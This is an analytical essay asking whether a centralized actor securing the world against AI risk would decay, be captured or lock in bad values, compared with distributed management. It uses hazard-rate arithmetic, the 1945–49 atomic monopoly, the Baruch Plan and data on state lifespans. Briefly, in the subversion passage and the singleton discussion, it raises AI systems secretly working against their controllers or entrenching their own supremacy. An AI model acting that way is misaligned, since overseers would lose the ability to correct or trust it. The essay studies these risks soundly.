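# Would a centralized end to AI risk last? Its remaining dangers compared with distributed management

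## The objection to distributed management and the reply to it

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. People who take that danger seriously disagree about what dealing with it would involve. Under distributed management, many independent actors (governments, companies, regulators, research groups) continuously keep the risk down, without any of them having overall control. A centralized exit is a one-time change that gives a single actor enough control to prevent an AI catastrophe. This securing actor could be a state, a coalition, a company or an AI system, and it has to both bring about the new arrangement and keep it in force.

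Critics of distributed management object that it never ends the danger. Its defenders usually reply that centralized control is not permanent either, or that if it is, it may be permanently bad. Much of the dispute draws on older arguments about world government, and much of it depends on how long control would have to last to count as permanent.

### A small risk, repeated every year

The objection starts from the assumption that, under distributed management, the world faces a constant hazard rate h, which is the chance of an existential catastrophe in a given year if none has happened yet. The chance of survival is 1 − h for one year and (1 − h)^T for T years, which is about e^(−hT) when h is small. However small h is, the chance of survival falls towards zero as T grows. At 0.2% a year, humanity has an 82% chance of surviving 100 years and a 14% chance of surviving 1,000. The average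 wait for the catastrophe is 1/h, or 500 years.

The research group Convergence Analysis uses this reasoning against people who see risk management as a continual process in which the risk never becomes negligible. A society can live with a steady rate of factory fires because it can rebuild after each one, but it could not rebuild after extinction. *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* shows how demanding the requirement becomes over very long periods. A billion years contains ten million centuries, so almost any steady risk per century adds up to near-certain catastrophe. Keeping the total risk to 10% would require a risk of about one in a hundred million per century.

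This argument depends on the rate staying constant. If it started at 0.2% a year and fell smoothly, halving every century, the chance of surviving for ever would level off at about 75%. A commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* suggests that the risk might fall if humanity consisted of many units whose survival was independent, because the chance of losing all of them would shrink exponentially as their number grew. For ten settlements, each with an even chance of perishing, the chance of losing all ten would be about one in a thousand. An AI system able to copy itself across networks would undermine that independence, but the general point that the rate could fall still stands. The objection therefore needs the further premise that, without a securing actor, the rate will not fall fast enough.

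### Why the risk might not fall by itself

The best-known support for that premise is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn that can't be put back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom's main example is a world where anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery, so a few people willing to destroy cities would be enough to ruin everyone.

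The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, and no mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems when vital national interests are at stake. Motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom concludes that a general ability to survive black balls would require both extremely effective policing, probably with worldwide surveillance, and strong global governance. Either powerful multilateral institutions or one dominant superpower could provide that governance. AI is one of his examples. Developers racing towards superintelligence (AI far more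 capable than people) may have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing their lead to someone less careful.

This is weaker support than it may look. Bostrom counts as devastation the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. Either would be terrible but well short of an existential catastrophe. He also leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, and claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. In a 2018 post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson doubted the trend that made the idea seem urgent, because he had yet to see a data series showing that small groups can do more damage with guns, germs, bombs or hacking than they once could. His complaint concerns older technologies and settles little about AI, but much of the premise does rest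 on thought experiments.

AI safety researchers reached a similar view through the idea of a pivotal act. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* traces the term to a 2015 entry on the reference site Arbital, which defined it as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. The definition deliberately excludes delaying dangerous AI by a few years or decades, because the same danger would remain when the delay ended. A commenter on the post sensibly adds that a delay can count if somebody pairs it with a plan for using the time. If humanity only had to survive another six years for the plan to work, a six-year delay would be enough.

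The obvious example of a pivotal act is a securing actor using the first very powerful AI system to stop anyone from building a dangerous one, but the definition does not require a single actor. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* accepts that humanity should make a large change of course but objects to one person, institution or AI system making the whole change. It argues that an institution's willingness to carry out such an act has harmful side effects, which might outweigh the benefit or prevent the act altogether. Another critic, in the discussion of the pivotal-act post, compares AI safety to the safety of a nuclear power plant, where engineers rely on many layers of defence and seldom on one heroic intervention. The analogy is good for showing how to lower h but weaker as a reply to the arithmetic, because plants with layered defences still have a failure rate.

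### One actor in control, and four ways it can fail

A centralized exit points towards what Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. It can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it can control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or even a universally accepted moral code that enforces itself. Any of these could solve global coordination problems such as arms races. A securing actor needs less power, because it has to control dangerous AI but not taxation. Still, an actor able to stop every state from building such AI would be close to being a singleton.

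Bostrom also acknowledges that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad with it, because "all the eggs are in one basket." When a single state stagnates today, rivals may overtake it or intervene, some of its people may leave, foreign inventions still reach it, and its reformers can learn from better-run neighbours. A bad singleton would have no neighbours to provide these checks. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might reduce this risk by deliberately keeping a variety of societies within itself. He adds that a singleton "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies allowed it to prevent internal challenges. Some later writers think that advanced AI could preserve an institution for millions of years.

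Those worries contain most of the reply to the objection. The reply has four parts, which need separate treatment because evidence for one often doesn't support another.

Decay is the securing actor's loss of competence, unity or control over time. In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson worries that a world government may decay as large software systems and empires do, though he leaves the question open. Such software accumulates dependencies between its parts until every change becomes difficult, and its owners eventually replace it. Legal codes grow tangled in much the same way, older firms grow more slowly, and empires rise and then fall. But biospheres and competitive industries keep renewing themselves, because new species and firms displace old ones. The analogies are uneven. In the research Hanson cites, a firm's chance of dying does not seem to depend on its age. He later added a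 survival analysis by Marten Scheffer and colleagues (2023) in which premodern states did become more vulnerable as they aged.

Capture happens when a person or small group takes over the securing actor and uses it for their own ends. Bostrom concedes in his paper on the vulnerable world that if a pernicious ideology or an interest group took over a world government, the regime might never permit the experiments that would reveal a better way to live. The surveillance his remedy requires makes capture more rewarding. He grants that building such a system creates a risk of totalitarianism even if its builders never intend to use it that way, and he proposes safeguards such as requiring several independent parties to consent before it operates. He also thinks that a careful project begun in calm times might lower the risk by preventing a worse one begun in a crisis.

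In subversion from within, insiders or the actor's own AI systems secretly work against the actor's stated purpose, possibly with no outward change. Bostrom mentions in a note that someone might subvert a well-intentioned surveillance project while it is being built, or that design flaws might show up only after a period of normal operation. The problem is more serious for AI, because the securing actor would probably rely on AI systems to detect forbidden AI development. If those systems had goals of their own, they would themselves be the danger.

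Lock-in occurs when a feature of the world becomes very unlikely to change for an extremely long time. Even if a securing actor remained competent, united and loyal to its founders, the result could be a disaster if the founders had bad values or made a mistake. Convergence Analysis raises this concern about what it calls an AI Leviathan, a single well-controlled AI system or AI-enhanced agency with the power to enforce security. Once an AI Leviathan is in charge, it may be impossible to correct an error in its construction.

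*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* takes the reply furthest, arguing that Bostrom's remedy would probably increase existential risk overall. The essay compares controlling a global surveillance state to aligning a powerful AI, which means getting it to pursue the goals its makers intended. Whatever its purpose, the state must stay in power to achieve it, and this gives it a reason to suppress dissent. The essay supposes that at least 15% of the world's people would strongly resist, so executing dissenters might by itself meet Bostrom's definition of devastation. States have killed on a huge scale before, so this danger should be taken seriously. But the 15% figure is a guess, and past atrocities cannot show that a surveillance state would increase total risk unless they are combined with an estimate of the risk without one.

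### Unequal risks and opposite failures

The formula applies to securing actors too. If a centralized order has a constant yearly chance of failing, its chance of survival also tends to zero, and anyone who rejects distributed management purely because its risk never reaches zero should reject that order as well. The reply succeeds to this extent, but it doesn't show that the two arrangements are equally dangerous. If the yearly chance of catastrophe is 0.2% under distributed management and 0.02% under a securing actor, the chances of surviving 1,000 years are 14% and 82%, even though both eventually approach zero. If the two rates were reversed, distributed management would have the same advantage.

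A fair comparison also has to include entry risk, the chance that trying to set up a centralized order ends in catastrophe or in a bad permanent order. In his note on singletons, Bostrom warns of this risk, especially when one nation tries to create a singleton by force against powerful opponents, but he adds that trying to prevent a singleton can also do harm.

Comparisons between such plans should weigh how likely each is to succeed and how bad things would be if it failed. Convergence Analysis instead proposes that an AI Leviathan is not worth building if the first transformative AI is more likely to pursue problematic goals than a moratorium on AI development is to succeed without a Leviathan. If the chance of problematic goals is 30% and the moratorium has a 20% chance of working, the Leviathan is not worth building under this rule, even though its AI would have a 70% chance of having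 acceptable goals.

Locking in bad values is also worse than the decay of a securing actor. After such a decay, the world may return to something like distributed management, perhaps with less practice at it, whereas the lock-in is itself an existential catastrophe, even if everyone is alive.

Decay and lock-in are also opposite predictions. The first is that the order will not last, and the second is that it will last too long. For any particular order, the probabilities that it collapses within a given period and that it outlasts that period must add up to 100%, so a critic who rates both as very likely has counted some futures twice. Hanson reconciles the two worries by applying them to different governments. In *World Government* he observes that a government without outside threats could more easily preserve itself even if it were harmful, but would also be prone to promise more than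 it could deliver. In *Beware Competent World Govt* he distinguishes these governments by competence. He argues that world governments built on existing forms of government probably would not last long, but that a futarchy, his proposed system in which people choose goals and betting markets select the policies, might be competent enough to last. Given the goal of preserving itself and pleasing its residents, it might suppress rivals effectively while humanity dwindled comfortably towards extinction.

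Hanson describes rot in software and law as largely growing rigidity. A single actor that secured the world against AI risk might rot in this way, losing the competence to recognize a new danger while keeping enough force to stop anyone else from dealing with it.

Precautions against one failure can also make another more likely. Convergence Analysis discusses Samuel Hammond's suggestion of a "bounded leviathan" that humanity would still control. Keeping that control guards against locking in the builders' mistakes, but malicious or unwise people can then seize it.

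### How long security has to last

The strength of the reply depends on what the centralized exit was supposed to achieve. The philosopher Toby Ord calls the goal existential security, a condition in which existential risk "is low and stays low" (*The Precipice*, quoted in *What is existential security?*). The risk need not be zero, but it must either keep trending downwards or be stable and extremely low. Convergence Analysis accepts AI risk staying negligible either indefinitely or only until people have had time to plan carefully what should come next. It asks for an expected time to failure of several hundred or several thousand years, and for an order that keeps humanity's options open in the meantime.

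If security has to be indefinite, decay is a serious objection. An order that falls apart after 600 years has failed, and its defenders need to explain why it would last for millions. If security has to last only long enough for planning, 600 years may be enough, and it is an advantage if the order fades once the planning is done. But relaxing the standard to defend the securing actor also weakens the original objection to distributed management. A constant hazard rate of 0.2% a year gives an expected time to failure of 500 years, which is arguably within the range Convergence Analysis asks for, even though it carries an 18% chance of catastrophe in the first century.

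The shorter standard does much less to weaken concerns about capture and lock-in. If a faction takes over the securing actor in its fourth decade and forbids any reconsideration of its rule, the planning that the order was meant to protect never happens.

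## The American atomic monopoly and the Baruch Plan, 1945 to 1949

Somebody has to set up a securing actor before it can fail in any of these ways. The closest attempt so far concerned atomic weapons. The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and for four years no other country had one. During that time the American government formally offered to hand the dangerous parts of the technology to an international authority. Several prominent people argued that it should instead use the bomb, or the threat of it, to stop anyone else from building one. The offer failed, the government ignored the argument for force, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

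### Two versions of an international authority

The American proposal began with a State Department committee under Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power agency. A panel of consultants led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, did most of the work. Their report of March 1946 took as its first principle that "intrinsically dangerous activities" must not be left to nations (Atomic Archive, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*). According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), the consultants thought that a ban backed by inspectors would not be enough. They wanted an Atomic Development Authority to control the world's uranium and thorium, run every plant that could make bomb material, and do its own weapons research. States would keep civilian research and power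 stations.

The consultants also planned for the Authority's collapse. The Authority would spread its plants across many countries in a "strategic balance", so that no single state would hold them all if the organization broke down. Few plans for a centralized order provide for its decay in this way. The drawback was that several countries would have bomb-making plants on their own soil. An American spokesman soon estimated that a state seizing one could make a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

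That spokesman was Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman appointed to represent the United States on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. His speech of 14 June 1946, in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept the central idea of the report. The Authority would own or manage all atomic activity that threatened world security, and would license and inspect the rest. This would make cheating easier to spot, because a dangerous plant in anyone else's hands would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose. Baruch also insisted that the Authority lead the world in atomic research, with a monopoly on research into explosives, because an agency that fell behind might not recognize misuse.

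Baruch's main addition to the earlier report was punishment for violators. The report had relied on openness and cooperation to give warning of a violation, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Baruch demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", and he wanted to remove the five great powers' veto in the UN Security Council wherever it might protect a violator. He also left more of the mining and refining to private industry. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the system was working. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), this meant that the Authority first had to be able to ensure that no other state could build the bomb.

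The Baruch Plan would have been only a partial centralized exit. The Authority would have had a monopoly on production and expertise, but Baruch proposed no armed force for it in his speech. Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and the commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, all thought the veto was not the main issue. Whatever the voting rule, if a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to go to war. They were probably right, so the final say would have stayed with a few heavily armed states.

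### Why the Soviet Union refused

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy every existing bomb within three months. Each state would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would remain. Since only the United States had any bombs, it would have disarmed before anyone could check on the Soviet Union.

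The order of steps in Baruch's plan was just as lopsided. A survey of uranium would come first, so the Soviet Union would reveal its resources while the United States kept its bombs and went on making more. Wallace observed that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. The United States was asking for information on both before deciding whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could have withdrawn early after giving up very little.

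Fairer stages would not have removed the underlying difficulty. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have revealed targets for their bombs and allowed foreigners to move freely in a closed police state. The Soviet physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn expected any controlling organization to be American in practice, which was a reasonable fear given American dominance of the UN in 1946.

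Stalin also probably did not want an agreement, whatever its terms. *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway for the Wilson Center, examines cables from late 1946 between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. In November Molotov suggested adding permanent international inspection to the Soviet position, and Stalin agreed, but Holloway doubts that either man thought a deal possible or even desirable. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, and in the meantime he wanted to deny the United States any political benefit from its monopoly. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

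The Americans were hardly more sincere. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the administration had lost whatever hope it had of an agreement by mid-1946 and kept negotiating for propaganda. On 31 December the Commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council was enough to stop the plan, and the official history published by OSTI, an office of the US Department of Energy, calls it a dead letter by early 1947.

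### Spies, publications and the end of the monopoly

American officials could only guess how long the monopoly would last. In September 1944 two of the government's leading science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, warned that other countries could catch up within four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project (the wartime programme that built the bomb), was far less worried, and thought the Soviet Union lacked both high-grade uranium and the precision industry to use it. One American war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956, and many officials were so sure of their lead that they opposed a programme to detect Soviet tests. The Soviet test of August 1949 surprised most American intelligence officers and military planners.

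Spies helped the Soviet Union build its first atomic bomb, which closely followed the design of the one dropped on Nagasaki. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed account of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist, and David Greenglass, an army machinist, supplied more information. Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union one or two years. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), Holloway judged that it could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one.

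Those estimates can only be rough, but they fit the other evidence. Even with stolen drawings, the Soviet Union had to obtain uranium and build reactors, and in 1946 its engineers were still struggling with their first experimental reactor and with large-scale uranium separation. One historian whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite thinks the Soviet programme cost more than the American one. In 1951 the Soviet Union tested a lighter and more powerful bomb of its own design. The monopoly might therefore have lasted six or seven years instead of four if Fuchs and the others had been loyal.

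Some of the useful information was public. In August 1945 the American government published the Smyth Report, a semi-technical account of how it had made the bomb, and the Soviet secret police had 30,000 copies printed in translation. Groves supported publication because he wanted to justify the project's cost and to mark out what people could safely discuss. For the second edition, he cut a passage about an unexpected problem in the plutonium reactors, but Soviet readers compared the two editions and noticed the omission.

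Fuchs's spying was subversion from within, since he was a trusted insider working for the rival his project was meant to stay ahead of. It happened years before anyone could have set up a securing actor. A country that hopes to turn a technical lead into lasting control has to keep its secrets while it is hiring quickly and working with allies.

### The argument for acting while only one side had the bomb

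The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had opposed the First World War, was a surprising advocate of using the monopoly. In September 1945 he wrote privately that only an American war on Russia within two years, leading to a world empire, could save the world, though he added that this was something "which I should not dream of advocating."

In public, Russell advocated an ultimatum. Perkins (1994) traces this position through more than a dozen speeches and articles in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*. In October 1945 Russell proposed a confederation with a monopoly of armed force. If the Soviet Union refused to join, it would face a war he regarded as justifiable. In December 1947 he suggested that a Western alliance should offer Russia membership and go to war if it refused, though he was inclined to think it would accept.

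His reasoning closely resembles the objection to distributed management. In June 1948 he conceded that a precarious peace might hold for a while but thought the history of human folly made war likely sooner or later. That November, answering a question after a talk at Westminster School, he said the West would have three options if Soviet aggression continued. It could fight before the Soviet Union had atomic bombs and win fairly quickly, fight afterwards and win amid frightful carnage, or submit. He ruled out submission and thought the choice between the other two was clear.

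Scholars still disagree about what to call Russell's proposal. Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, argues that Russell proposed a conditional threat intended to prevent war, and contrasts him with the mathematician John von Neumann, who reportedly favoured bombing the Soviet Union at once. Perkins calls the proposal a conditional form of preventive war, and thinks its morality depends heavily on whether Russell expected the threat to work. For entry risk, the label matters much less than the chance that the threatened state refuses. Russell himself said in 1959 that "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called."

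Russell grew less confident that the Soviet government would give way. In 1947 he thought it highly probable. In March 1948, after the communist coup in Czechoslovakia, he offered no opinion. By May he was telling an American correspondent, Walter Marseille, that he did not expect the Russians to yield without war, though he still endorsed the policy. The diplomat George Kennan had warned in 1947 that tactless threats could leave the Kremlin unable to back down even when doing so was sensible. Nobody ever gave Stalin a real ultimatum, so how he would have responded is unknown, but Holloway's and Gromyko's accounts of his determination to have the bomb suggest that Russell's later pessimism was justified.

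Like Russell, several American generals favoured force, and in 1949 the military analyst George Eliot called for Washington to demand that the Soviet Union accept the Baruch Plan or face atomic attack. The government did not do this, partly because it could not have been confident of success. It had 13 atomic bombs at the end of 1947 and about 50 in 1948, and it had problems assembling and delivering them. Soviet atomic sites were widely scattered, and American planners had great difficulty choosing targets. The army had shrunk rapidly since 1945, and the public was tired of war. Many officials also believed that diplomacy and alliances could contain the Soviet Union, and their confidence in the American lead made the matter seem less urgent. Zaidi and Dafoe think that better intelligence about Soviet progress might have made a strike a realistic option.

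They expect that even a limited strike would probably have led to general war, with Soviet forces occupying Europe and parts of Asia for at least a year. They crudely estimate millions of Soviet deaths and hundreds of thousands or more among America's allies, but admit they have no clear source for this. Such a war would have been a moral disaster, but nowhere near an existential catastrophe. Even Bostrom's 15% threshold for devastation would have meant more than 350 million deaths at the time. By 1959 there were over 10,000 nuclear weapons, and a war would have been far worse. The uncomfortable part of Russell's argument is that waiting made forcible entry more dangerous, so anyone who expected to need it eventually had a reason to act early, when there was least evidence that it was necessary.

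An ultimatum that worked could still have led to a bad permanent order. Russell wanted the Western alliance to "impose itself upon the whole world" and remain uniquely powerful until it had educated everyone into sanity. He did not explain what would make the alliance give up that power. NSC-68, an American strategy paper of 1950, rejected a surprise attack partly because it would be "morally corrosive" and partly because a satisfactory international order would be hard to build after such a war.

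Russell's list of alternatives also left out the one that occurred, in which both sides had the bomb and did not use it on each other. Perkins notes that Russell himself had described something like it in 1945, when he suggested that an American-led alliance might keep the peace without a world government. The absence of nuclear war since 1949 is good evidence against the near-certainty of early war that Russell sometimes implied, but weak evidence that the yearly risk was negligible. If the risk had been 1% a year, the chance of getting through the next 77 years without a nuclear war would have been about 46%. At 5% a year, it would have been about 2%.

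### A lead without the means to enforce it

The United States never had enough control during its atomic monopoly to be a securing actor, so the monopoly does not count as a centralized order that decayed. It could destroy a city but could not find a hidden reactor, and it did not know how quickly the Soviet Union, its only serious rival, was progressing. It secretly tried to buy up the world's high-grade uranium, which was the closest it came to suppressing other programmes, and it never tried to close Soviet facilities by force. The case therefore provides considerable evidence about how a lead disappears and why rivals refuse to let one actor secure the world, but almost none about how long a completed singleton would last.

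The Baruch Plan's failure is a single episode in unusual circumstances, so it is limited evidence even about whether centralized control can be established. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) suggests, with superintelligent AI in mind, that a powerful monopoly may be much less feasible than partial enforcement. That may be true, but in 1946 the monopoly had to be negotiated with Stalin, and other rivals might be easier to persuade. Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan failed for so many reasons, each sufficient on its own, that better diplomacy would probably not have saved it.

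They also list differences between the two technologies that could make a lead in AI harder or easier to keep. It should be harder because private companies develop most AI, knowledge of it is widespread, and its development is harder to verify than a nuclear test. But they see no obvious point at which the strategic value of AI would level off, as that of nuclear weapons does once a country can be sure of retaliating. An AI system might also help its owner find and disable rival projects, which was the ability the United States lacked in 1948.

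## The Soviet Union and the decay of governments without rivals

The American monopoly on the atomic bomb never led to a world government, so evidence about how long one might last has to come from ordinary governments, nearly all of which had neighbours. Some neighbours invaded, some showed people a better way to live, and some moved in after a government had collapsed from internal causes. A singleton would have no neighbours, so how long it lasted would depend on which causes of collapse could still operate without them.

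### Why the Soviet Union and Maoist China changed

In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) considers whether a totalitarian government, one that tries to control almost every part of its subjects' lives, could rule the whole world and stay in power. In extracts he posted on Econlib (2005), he notes that the main totalitarian regimes did not last very long. Hitler's Germany ended in military defeat after less than thirteen years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died in 1953, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao died in 1976, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume relatively normal lives and began moving towards a market economy.

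Caplan asks whether these regimes were short-lived by nature or by accident. If by nature, totalitarianism probably isn't a global catastrophic risk. If by accident, later tyrants could learn from the mistakes of earlier ones and rule indefinitely.

The Soviet and Chinese regimes changed from the inside, and Caplan attributes this largely to succession. A founding tyrant may be a fanatic, but he eventually dies, and his successors come from an elite that believes less than he did. Nikita Khrushchev, who had served Stalin, denounced him within three years of Stalin's death. Senior officials' belief weakened further because they could see that freer societies were much richer. Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, had travelled in Western Europe and Canada before he took office, and Deng toured Japan, Singapore and the United States around the time he began his reforms.

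A regime could try to shield its future leaders from such influences, but a country that cuts itself off falls behind its rivals. Caplan calls this the totalitarian dilemma. Lasting rule depends on reliable successors, but competing with free countries exposes them to influences that make them less reliable. On technology, he concludes that "the great danger is anything that helps solve the problem of succession." That might be a ruler who does not age, a dependable way to choose loyal heirs, or AI systems that replace officials. The great political danger is movement towards world government, because a regime that covered the whole world could isolate its elite without falling behind anyone.

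Caplan's account rests on very few cases, and not every regime fits it. Power in North Korea has passed from father to son to grandson, and the regime has lasted 78 years, nine more than the Soviet Union, next door to a far richer and freer South Korea. It has fallen behind, as the dilemma implies, but it has not collapsed. Rich neighbours therefore undermine tyrannies less reliably than the Soviet case suggests.

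The Chinese case also shows that an institution can outlast its original purpose. The Communist Party gave up most of Mao's economic programme and still governs China. If tyrants had founded a securing actor, it would be a relief if their successors believed less in the founders' aims. But if the founders had wanted to stop dangerous AI, the same process could leave a powerful institution whose leaders no longer saw the point of its main task. This kind of decay would not need a foreign example to trigger it, and success would make it more likely because later officials would never have seen the danger for themselves.

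### What Caplan's 5% estimate covers

In a later post on Econlib, Caplan quotes his chapter's "unconditional probability" of 5% that a world totalitarian government will emerge during the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. By unconditional he means the probability given everything he now knows. The estimate does not assume that anyone has set up a world government.

Anyone deciding whether to attempt a centralized exit needs to know the chance of lasting tyranny if a world government does come about. Because a world totalitarian government is one kind of world government, this chance is 5% divided by the chance of getting any world government in the next thousand years, which makes it higher than 5%. It would be 10% if the chance of a world government were 50%, and 25% if that chance were 20%. These figures are averages over every kind of world government, including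 empires built by conquest, and a carefully designed one might do better.

Caplan also warns that exaggerated fears of doom could become the reason for uniting the world, and that a united world would be the greater threat. He thinks the history of totalitarianism shows that people underrate moderation and inaction. Countries that did nothing about poverty in the twentieth century often grew rich gradually, while countries that waged total war on it often stifled growth and starved.

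His comparison depends heavily on how large the original danger is. In the same post he says that of all the threats in the book, which include AI, asteroids and nanotechnology, only nuclear war gives him pause, and he isn't sure the others threaten his life more than air travel does. Anyone who agrees should refuse to build a world government to deal with them. But at the 0.2% a year used earlier for distributed management, the chance of an existential catastrophe over a thousand years is 86%. A world government with a 25% chance of producing a millennium of tyranny would then be worth considering, provided it removed most of the other risk. The poverty analogy also fits extinction poorly, because a country that waits too long to deal with poverty can still grow rich later.

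Readers of the 2005 post argued about whether having no rival governments would help a tyrant. Herb Kahler thought a would-be despot would lose his usual excuse for taking extraordinary powers, an enemy abroad. He also thought a constitution planned in advance would be safer than an empire that grew by accident. Another reader, James, replied that governments already disregard written limits and would do so more readily if their subjects had nowhere else to go. Kahler has a point about foreign enemies, but Stalin in his purges and Mao in the Cultural Revolution both found plenty of enemies at home.

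### Hanson's case that a single government would rot

Caplan fears a government that keeps working for its rulers, but Robin Hanson is less sure that it would keep working for anyone. *Will World Government Rot?* also starts from the absence of rivals. It lists a well-entrenched totalitarian regime among the downsides of global governance, but adds the possibility that the whole world system would slowly lose its ability to adapt.

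Hanson's clearest example is large software programs, which grow rigid as hurried changes tangle their parts together. Engineers can "refactor" a program, reorganizing it to make it flexible again, but this usually only postpones its replacement. The emperor Justinian did something similar for law in the sixth century, when he had Roman law restructured and simplified. Napoleon later adapted the result, which European conquest spread around the world.

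Biospheres and competitive industries avoid this decay even though most of their parts decay. Hanson suggests that most species adapt to stable environments and may slowly rot, and that the rare species forced by changing environments to stay flexible replenish the biosphere. Customers can leave an ageing firm for a competitor, but innovation falls sharply when a few firms dominate an industry. Intrusive regulation coordinated across the world can also sharply reduce innovation, and Hanson blames it for much of the rising cost of nuclear power.

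A world government would resemble a firm with no competitors and no possibility of new ones. It could reform itself, but the officials in charge of the reform would often be those who had benefited from the old arrangements, and nobody could point to a better-run government elsewhere. A software company usually builds a new program alongside the old one before abandoning it, but nobody would be allowed to build a second world government alongside the first.

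Ten states that can replace one another are far better than a lone state at keeping science, law and prosperity alive somewhere. Suppose that a state works well for 200 years on average, then decays and takes 20 years to recover or give way to a successor. A lone state would be out of action about 9% of the time. If ten such states failed independently, the chance that all were out of action at any given time would be about one in 26 billion.

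Preventing an AI catastrophe may be a different kind of task. If a dangerous system built in any one country could destroy all the others, every state has to do its job, and with ten states the chance that at least one is failing at a given moment is about 61%. Competition corrects decay only when the damage stays local long enough for someone else to take over. Hanson's argument is therefore strong on stagnation but much weaker on the danger that a centralized exit is meant to remove.

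It is also generous to assume that governments are independent of one another. Hanson describes countries already converging informally, because an integrated community of elites makes each one reluctant to depart far from the global consensus on pandemics, medicine, finance or nuclear power. Distributed management could decay in much the same way as a government without rivals if its members all copied one another.

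He ends with questions, including whether it would be enough to keep global governance simple and modular, with few dependencies between its parts. A reader of the post proposes that a world government should deal with planet-wide threats and guarantee human rights while leaving almost everything else to smaller units, which could fail and recover separately. This design would suit a securing actor with one narrow job better than a government that also ran schools and collected taxes. But AI changes quickly, so the rules on what counts as dangerous would need constant revision, and repeated revision creates tangled dependencies.

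### The risk of collective suicide

Hanson also worries that a world government might end humanity even if it never decayed. A person whose mood changed every month, and who would die in any month it turned suicidal, would need a thousand safe months in a row to live for 83 years. A government with the power to end humanity would need a similar unbroken run, and Hanson would like humanity's future to last for trillions of years. If the government's yearly risk were 13.4 in 100,000, a typical suicide rate for people in a rich country, it would have a 98.7% chance of lasting a century but only a 26% chance of lasting 10,000 years.

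This is the constant-rate argument against distributed management, applied to the singleton. The comparison with a person's moods probably overstates the risk, because many people in a government would have to agree, and procedures would slow them down. Most of the communities that have killed themselves had lost a battle and preferred death to capture. A government without foreign enemies would never face that choice, although the losing side in a civil war might.

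If several powers could each destroy humanity, survival would depend on every one of them never doing so, so on this argument one such power is safer than five. Unification adds to the danger only if it creates an ability to kill everyone that no state has now. It might, because killing every last person would take detailed monitoring and control, which a securing actor would also need to find forbidden AI projects.

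### What the lifespans of past states measure

In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) estimated how a premodern state's chance of ending in a given year changed with its age. They applied survival analysis, a method for studying deaths in organisms and failures in machines, to hundreds of states. The estimated chance rose steeply over roughly the first two centuries and then stayed about the same.

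A person's risk of dying doubles every six or seven years after infancy, according to *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse, suggests analysis* (2023), which is why so few people pass 100. The risk for states levels off instead, so a few of the 324 in the sample lasted much longer than usual. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) reports the same pattern in a second database of 291 polities, and says the average state lasted about 200 years.

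Other samples give different results. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) describes two earlier studies. Arbesman looked at 42 empires between 3000 BCE and 600 CE and found that risk did not change with age, so an empire was as likely to end at 20 years as at 200. A study of 22 Chinese dynasties found a power-law distribution of lifespans, which, taken literally, would mean that a dynasty's risk fell as it aged. Yet Chi Xu, one of Scheffer's co-authors, says that Chinese dynasties had an upper limit of around 300 years. The study by Scheffer and colleagues has by far the largest sample and deserves the most weight, but how risk changes with age is not settled.

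Taken at face value, the 200-year average lifespan of premodern states is just short of the several hundred years that Convergence Analysis wants a securing actor to last. A constant yearly risk of 0.5% gives that average, and it leaves a less than 1% chance of lasting a thousand years. This would very strongly support the claim that centralized control decays if the end of a premodern state were the same sort of event as the failure of a securing actor.

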